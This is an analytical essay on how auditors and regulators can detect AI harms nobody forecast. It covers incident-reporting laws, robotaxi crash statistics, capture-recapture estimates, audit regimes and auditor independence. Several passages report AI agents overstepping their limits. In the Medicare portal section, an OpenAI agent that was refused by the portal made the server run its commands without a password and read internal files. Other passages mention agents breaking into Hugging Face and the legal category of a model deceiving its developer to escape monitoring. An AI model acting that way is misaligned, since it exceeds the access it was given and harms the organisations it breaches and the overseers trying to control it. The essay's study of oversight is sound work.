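Linking the harm to the system is harder. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that providers must report to national authorities. The benefits system's developer would have to learn of the evictions from the office, and then find at least a reasonable likelihood that the system had caused them. If the forecast doesn't include how delays could lead to evictions, neither organisation has much reason to look for that link. The high-risk rules will not apply to benefits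 systems until December 2027.

Article 55 of the Act sets a separate duty for general-purpose models, and following the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. The code suits intrusions by agents better than Article 73 does because it has an extra category for cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

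California's definition is much narrower. It applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, so a typical vendor of benefits software would have no duty at all. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four reportable categories require actual harm:

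- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.

An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators narrowed some categories in this way while amending the bill.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face intrusion might meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets them all. They object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident qualifies until someone has investigated it, even though reports are meant to start that investigation.

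The word "catastrophic" also excludes most unmodelled harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of the ways the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Harm caused in any other way would not qualify as catastrophic, however large, and neither would small harms to thousands of separate people.

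A report that does qualify contains little that an auditor could use in a calculation. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to say how many people were affected, how much they lost or how much the model was used. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the state has to review only those from developers.

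Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much a report could change the government's or the public's understanding of a risk. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, or that expose a failure of safeguards. "Unexpected" is close to "unmodelled", so this version of the duty is the most useful to an auditor looking for harm that the forecast missed.

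The usual objection is that there would be too many reports. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Arnold and Llerena suggest brief, periodic reports for most events and urgent, detailed ones for the most serious. That seems workable, although state government staff would still have to read them. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards".

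New York and Illinois have copied California's definition, including its gaps. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists tasks that California still faces, including getting enough information about serious incidents to the government.

### Crashes per mile

Even complete incident reports would give an auditor only a count. If the number of incidents doubled, the system could have become twice as dangerous or people could be using it twice as much, and the auditor couldn't tell which without knowing how much the system was used.

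Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, have unusually good data on both. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. The company reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

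NHTSA publishes the crashes without the miles driven, so auditors can't calculate crash rates from its data alone. A fleet with 12 crashes in 2 million miles would look safer than one with 60 crashes in 30 million miles, but it would crash three times as often per mile, with 6 crashes per million miles instead of 2.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, publishes its mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Outsiders can repeat much of the analysis because the crash reports are public, but they still disagree about what comparison is fair.

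One dispute is over how to count human drivers' crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage, while robotaxi companies have to report even fairly minor crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 police-recorded injury crashes over some distance and a robotaxi fleet reports 110 over the same distance. Without a correction, the fleet looks 10% worse. If police records miss 32% of the human crashes, the true human figure is about 147 and the fleet is 25% better. If they miss only 20%, the figure is 125 and the fleet is 12% better. The correction matters less when the difference is large. A fleet with 20 crashes would be at least 80% better in all three cases.

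Analysts also disagree about which human miles and drivers to compare robotaxis with. Human averages include motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile than on city streets, so a fair comparison needs similar roads, hours and weather. The averages also include drunk drivers and old cars. The average driver is the right baseline for asking whether robotaxis reduce injuries across a city, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs the crash rate of sober professionals.

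Deaths are too rare to support strong claims by either side. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. Even with no deaths in 56.7 million miles, the upper limit would be 5.3 per 100 million, nearly five times the human rate.

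### School buses in Austin

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus has stopped with its lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In November 2025, Austin's school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times that school year. The evidence came from cameras the district had installed on its buses to catch human drivers who break this law.

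None of the 19 cars hit anyone, so the crash-reporting order did not apply and the violations did not count toward Waymo's crash rate. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children got on and off buses, and Waymo declined. The cameras recorded more violations after Waymo updated its software, and in December the company issued a software recall.

Waymo had presumably planned for school buses, so it probably misestimated the risk rather than failing to model it. The case is still a useful example for auditors because the cameras belonged to someone with no stake in the result and recorded violations whether or not anyone complained.

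Waymo's violations should be divided by the number of times its cars met a stopped school bus, not by miles driven, because most miles include no school bus. If the cars met a stopped bus 1,900 times, they broke the law in 1% of encounters, but if they met one 190 times, they did so in 10%. To compare Waymo with human drivers, an auditor could take a random sample of the bus footage and count, for each group, the vehicles that should have stopped and how many of them didn't. The result would cover only buses with cameras in one district.

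### Estimating the cases nobody reported

An auditor with two incomplete lists of evictions can estimate how many evictions are on neither list. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many harms both AI judges missed. It comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

At the benefits office, complaints identify 90 households that landlords evicted after a delayed payment. A housing charity knows of 60, and 18 are on both lists, so the auditor knows of 90 + 60 − 18 = 132 households. Of the charity's 60 households, 18 had complained, or 30%. If 30% of all evicted households complained, the 90 complaints represent 300 evictions. In general:

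Estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) / cases on both = 90 × 60 / 18 = 300

The estimate implies that 168 households are on neither list. It is imprecise because only 18 households are on both lists, and its 95% range is very roughly 200 to 390. It covers all evictions after a delay, not only those that the system caused.

The assumption that the two lists are independent often fails, because the same circumstances lead people to both. Suppose half of the 300 households have a social worker, and 50% of that half complain and 35% contact the charity, compared with 10% and 5% of the rest. The lists would still contain 90 and 60 households on average, but 27 would be on both, and the estimate would fall to 200. The auditor would miss a third of the evictions, mostly among households without a social worker.

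The same thing happens if one source sends cases to the other. If the charity had helped 12 more of its households to complain, there would be 102 complaints, an overlap of 30 and an estimate of 204. Households that would never contact either organisation, perhaps because they don't speak the language, do not affect the calculation.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the auditor failed to match 3 of the 18 shared households because of misspelled names, the overlap would be 15 and the estimate 360. The estimate would also be too high if families treated the charity as an alternative to complaining.

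An auditor can't tell from two lists alone which of these problems is present. A random sample can help because it doesn't depend on what households chose to do. If the auditor drew 50 evicted applicants at random from the court files and found 22 of them on at least one list, the lists would cover about 44% of cases. Dividing 132 by 0.44 gives 300 again, this time without assuming the lists are independent.

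Medicine has the best measurements of how much voluntary reporting misses. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the side effects doctors and others had reported with more thorough counts. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%. Complaints at the benefits office miss 70% of evictions. If they missed 94%, the office would have received 18 complaints instead of 90.

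Each AI system needs its own estimate of under-reporting, and it would be a mistake to correct incident counts with the rate for drugs. The correction is very sensitive to the rate: if 82% of incidents go unreported, the count must be multiplied by between five and six, but if 98% do, it must be multiplied by 50. AI incidents might well be harder to count than harms from drugs, because doctors have standard reporting forms and usually know which drugs a patient took, while a refused applicant may not know that software was involved.

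### Three months on the Medicare portal

Some cases missing from incident reports become public later. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal did, and the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from them.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
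| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

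OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor".

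The detection lag depends on who could act. OpenAI could restrict its agents once its staff knew, which took at most 54 days. Services Australia could close the portal only after its staff saw the email on day 84. Until then, anyone else could have used the same flaw.

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. Under a rule like California's, which allows 15 days from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it sent the email. New York's 72-hour limit would have moved the deadline to mid-August. Neither rule would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach, because both limits run from discovery, which also means that a developer that searches less carefully has fewer incidents it must report.

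Closer monitoring can shorten the earlier part. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company could therefore alert the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours. But an alarm detects only the behaviour that engineers designed it for. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and in October it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

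Delays before incidents come to light make recent months look safer than they were. Auditors can correct for this the way insurers correct for claims that have not yet been filed. If 40% of past incidents came to light within three months, and 20 incidents from the latest quarter are known, the likely total for the quarter is 50. The estimate will be wrong if the delays have changed, as they probably did when OpenAI began its review, and it leaves out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

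The recipient can also add to the delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where the message waited almost 36 hours, and staff then took four days to confirm the flaw. Services Australia had missed deadlines before. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the national audit office found Services Australia had processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

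In early advice sent to the prime minister on 12 October, an Australian parliamentary committee on AI recommended that developers of frontier models track incidents and report them promptly to the government by clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The committee also wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts might help companies discover incidents sooner, which a reporting deadline can't do.

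On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for mandatory standards, including prompt incident reporting, and a new regulator. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that on the same day the government accepted 18 recommendations from a separate review, which asked officials to consider reporting deadlines but set no rule or start date. Legislation is due in 2027.

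According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report added a protection for companies that report incidents. Regulators could not penalise a company using information it had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. This removes one reason to keep quiet about an incident, though a company might still do so for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

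## What existing audits measure

Auditors can look for harm without waiting for someone to report it. Whether they find harm the developer did not forecast depends on what the audit's rules require and allow them to examine. These rules differ widely among New York City's bias audits of hiring software, the European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms, and audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

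### Hiring software in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

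Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 men (25%) and 40 of 200 women (20%). The impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

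If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25.

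The required ratios leave out age and disability, and they don't measure whether the tool rejects people who could do the job. A tool that rejected qualified applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. Another harm appears only across employers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that when several decision-makers share a model, a person rejected by one tends to be rejected by all. To detect this, an auditor would have to follow the same applicants across employers, which the law doesn't require.

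Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

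Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI, including hiring software, in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, such as older and disabled people. The law covers more harm than the New York ratios do, but it doesn't require an audit, so someone still has to discover the discrimination.

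### Large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much wider scope. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. For most of these, the Act refers to "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a harm that has already occurred counts even if the platform never forecast it.

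The platforms must also pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they have met their obligations. The auditor judges whether the platform assessed and reduced its risks diligently, but does not estimate how much harm occurred. The platform also gives the auditor the indicators and benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform measured teenagers' well-being by how many of them turned on a screen-time reminder, an auditor could confirm the number without learning how well they slept.

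Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, and several had negative overall opinions. But an overall opinion is a poor guide to harm, because a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes it negative, whether the problem is a badly designed complaint form or a failure to protect children.

In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), legal scholar Daphne Keller argues that audits encourage platforms to turn decisions about speech into standardised, countable steps, which can replace careful judgement. The same pressure would favour measuring harms that are easy to count.

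The Act's rules on data access are more promising for finding unmodelled harm. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. The researchers choose the question, so they can investigate a harm that neither the platform nor its auditor has considered. They would still need outcome data from other sources, such as a health survey whose participants agree to link their answers to their platform data. Platforms have also resisted a simpler duty to let researchers use public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for breaching that duty.

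### Four levels of assurance

No settled rules exist yet for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels range from the lowest, where the auditor mostly relies on what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

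| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents | Tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only sophisticated tests reveal; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
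| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some system internals; samples of logs; past incidents; staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems in systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and decisions; continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware; collusion |
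| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. In January they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be practical during 2027 if companies and funders immediately invested heavily.

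Higher levels cover more of the company because an accurate finding about one system can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor might approve a company's main product without examining a riskier internal model, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports OpenAI's finding that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. An audit of ChatGPT alone would have revealed little about the internal agents that broke into Hugging Face.

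A higher audit level doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of harm. At each level, auditors get access to the company's models, computers, documents and staff, but not to records of what later happened to the people affected. An AAL-4 audit could establish that a company had kept every safety commitment without showing whether anyone had lost a job because of its chatbot.

At the benefits office, an AAL-1 auditor would probably spend a few weeks testing the scoring component. An AAL-2 auditor would interview staff and might hear about the queue for manual checks. An AAL-3 auditor could demand every complaint the office had received, including those that mention eviction. No level requires the auditor to obtain the housing court's files.

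### Can an audit find a harm outside its criteria?

These examples suggest a general argument that audits can't find unmodelled harm:

1. An audit tests a system against stated criteria.
2. The criteria come from a list of known harms.
3. An unmodelled harm is not on the list.

If all three premises are true, an auditor could find an unmodelled harm only by accident.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says that auditors typically assess compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that the standard has to be measurable. Fairness has some measurable standards, such as the 0.8 threshold for impact ratios, but the paper finds that safety has few. Much safety research instead assumes that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

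Auditors can also look beyond predefined criteria. Brundage and colleagues want them to choose their own metrics and widen an audit when new issues emerge. They also consider loosely structured attempts to make a system misbehave essential for discovering new kinds of failure. An auditor with this freedom could notice the queue at the benefits office and decide to measure its effects.

Results are easier to dispute when auditors can choose their own metrics. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false alarms and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for each racial group. The two sides were using different criteria for fairness. Auditors can reduce such disputes by publishing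 their main metrics in advance, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and by labelling anything they add later as exploratory.

The second premise fails when a criterion concerns outcomes in general. Suppose a regulator required that applicants lose no more in total than they would under manual handling. The 300 evictions would count towards that total even though the criterion doesn't mention evictions. Bank back-testing is similar because it counts a trading loss whatever its cause. An outcome criterion still excludes some harms. For example, a limit on financial loss would leave out a child's distress. Using one also requires outcome records, which many operators don't have.

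The third premise is true only when the auditor takes the audit criteria from the developer's own forecast or claims. Otherwise, the criteria can include harms the developer didn't forecast. For example, if a housing charity had persuaded the regulator to add evictions to the criteria, the auditor would look for them even in a routine compliance check.

An audit's list of harms can also grow. Brundage and colleagues propose reviews after serious incidents as well as at fixed intervals. If someone traced one eviction to a delayed payment, the resulting review could find the other 299. It would come too late for the first household and would depend on someone making that connection, but it could measure harm that the original audit had no reason to examine.

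The argument therefore holds for narrow compliance audits, including New York City's, but not for all audits. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish compliance audits from large-scale impact audits, which look for unintended harms across whole populations and often need long-term data and expertise from several academic disciplines. A regulator that wants to find unmodelled harm has to commission an impact audit or pay to add an open-ended search to a compliance audit.

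### When developers respond to the audit

An audit can also change where harm occurs, because a developer that knows which harms the auditor will examine has a reason to spend its safety budget on those first and neglect others. This doesn't require deception, but Vadlamani and colleagues mention an extreme case from another industry that did. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the cars' software detected official tests and cut pollution only during them.

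*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models auditing as a game. The auditor announces how closely it will examine each harm, and the developer then decides how much effort to spend on reducing each one. The auditor sees only statistics, and an audit service first adds random noise to them so that nobody can use them to learn about an individual. More noise protects privacy better but makes harm harder to detect.

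For each harm *j*, let *g(j)* be the amount left after the developer's precautions and *w(j)* its importance to society. The observability score *η(j)* runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the auditor's follow-up work that goes to that harm, multiplied by how informative the noisy statistic is. The model has three main quantities:

- Audit exposure = Σ *η(j)* × *g(j)*
- True residual harm = Σ *w(j)* × *g(j)*
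- Observability gap = Σ *w(j)* × [1 − *η(j)*] × *g(j)*

The developer minimises its audit exposure plus the cost of its precautions, while society cares about true residual harm. The observability gap gives the most weight to important harms that the auditor can barely see. Because *η* is a score rather than a probability of detection, the gap isn't a literal estimate of undetected harm.

Suppose that, without precautions, a system would cause a million euros of harm a year through wrongful refusals and another million through evictions. Both harms have a weight of 1. Effort *m* on either harm costs 50,000 × *m*² euros and multiplies the harm by *e*^(−*m*). The developer has 100,000 euros to spend. The auditor devotes 75% of its follow-up work to refusals and 25% to evictions. If both statistics are 80% informative, the scores are 0.6 for refusals and 0.2 for evictions.

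| Rounded, in euros | Equal effort on both harms | Developer responds to the audit | Auditor ignores evictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals remaining | 368,000 | 292,000 | 243,000 |
| Evictions remaining | 368,000 | 498,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True residual harm | 736,000 | 790,000 | 1,243,000 |
| Audit exposure | 294,000 | 275,000 | 194,000 |
| Observability gap | 441,000 | 515,000 | 1,049,000 |

The developer spends the same amount in all three cases. When it responds to the audit, exposure falls by 7% but true harm rises by 7%. In the last column, evictions are not on the auditor's list, so their score is zero and the developer spends nothing on them. This case has the lowest exposure and the highest true harm. A regulator who saw only the audit results would think the system had become safer.

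Burnat and Davidson prove that the gap always widens in a simple case like the middle column, where two equally large harms are equally easy to reduce and the less visible one has at least as much weight in the gap. In other cases, the developer's response can narrow the gap if the auditor concentrates on the most important harms. In their example with three harms, one of them three times as important as the others, concentrating the audit on that one reduced the gap by 17%, although the developer then did less about the other two.

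One proposed algorithm plans an audit by predicting the developer's response. In simulations where some harms mattered more than others, it reduced the gap by 20% to 44% compared with dividing the auditor's attention equally. Nobody has yet tested whether real developers respond as the algorithm assumes. It also assumes that the developer knows the full audit plan and can't conceal harm or alter the statistics.

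The algorithm can't plan for an unmodelled harm because it needs every harm's size and weight as inputs. An auditor can reserve part of the budget for topics that it chooses at random or doesn't announce. If the developer expects that the auditor could examine any harm, it has less reason to neglect the ones missing from the published criteria.

### Degrees of independence

All of this assumes that the auditor wants to find harm and is free to report it. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that auditor independence is a matter of degree, and they grade it from 0 to 3 in three respects.

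One criterion is who controls the auditor. An audit scores 0 if the company reviews itself and 2 if the company pays a separate organisation to do it. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, companies pay for most third-party audits of their own algorithms. An audit scores 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access.

They also grade whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, because systems that share components tend to fail together. Suppose the system and the auditing model each miss 20% of faults. The share of faults that both miss is 4% if their misses are independent, but 12% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. If every pair of auditing models also has a correlation of 0.5, any number of them together is worth at most two independent models. By this standard, using an OpenAI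 model to analyse the Hugging Face intrusion was a weakness.

The last grade depends on who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an independently funded auditor with easily altered logs still gets a poor grade. Independence can't make up for a badly chosen question either. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance". They want each record to include a statement of what it covers and leaves out, which would help an auditor see that the benefits office's log ends before any eviction.

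### Evaluators inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would follow. Six days later Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluators' task includes finding blind spots. This makes the arrangement more useful for detecting unmodelled harm than a check of the company's claims.

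Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions were that AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business.

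Under a comparable EU rule for platform audits, an auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before or after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want stronger protection, because an auditor whose fee is fixed may still hope for another contract. They urge the field to make progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without depending on the companies they audit.

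METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, has fewer financial ties. It says it does not accept compensation for risk assessments, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, so it can still depend on their goodwill. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff.

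On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Excluding customer data protects users' privacy but also prevents METR from looking for unlisted harms in users' conversations.

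Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators.

### The right to publish

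Days before the METR announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. The terms Anthropic announced are more generous to METR. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

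Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so readers of a favourable report can't know whether the company would have approved an unfavourable one. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in this tier.

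METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR's objections included the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited as evidence. The review is good evidence that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but it tested the company's argument about a risk the company had already identified. It was therefore closer to a conformity audit than to a search for unlisted harm.

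An opinion column in Financial Express suggests a fair rule for disputes. Companies could correct errors and identify details that would help attackers, and an independent security reviewer would decide what to leave out of the public version. The auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement would stay on record. For harms that the models missed, the auditor should also be free to publish the topics it asked to examine but could not.

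### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on a company's staff to tell them where to look. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking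 too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company says the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

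OpenAI's statement gave no details of the breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could make audits harder. Staff who don't know which conversations with an auditor are safe may say less, and an auditor looking for unlisted harm relies heavily on what staff volunteer. Companies could reduce this problem with written rules on what employees may tell auditors. On 14 October METR proposed that companies also allow private interviews with staff.

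The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI and METR had therefore not publicly ended their cooperation, though the test may have taken place before the dismissals.

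### Licensed private auditors

All these arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to using independent external auditors. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit.

A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would go further by requiring developers of the most capable models to undergo review by independent verification organisations, which would be private auditors licensed by the government. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the duties would depend on the developer's size. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would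 require independent audits of AI models*.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of September, and that its main sponsor hoped for a November hearing. Another sponsor's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that no legislature can write testing rules that keep up with AI. It prefers a single public standard requiring adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, with competing auditors who improve their methods. The government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proved unreliable in practice. In principle, this gives auditors a reason to look for harms that nobody has listed, because they would be accountable for outcomes as well as for following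 a procedure.

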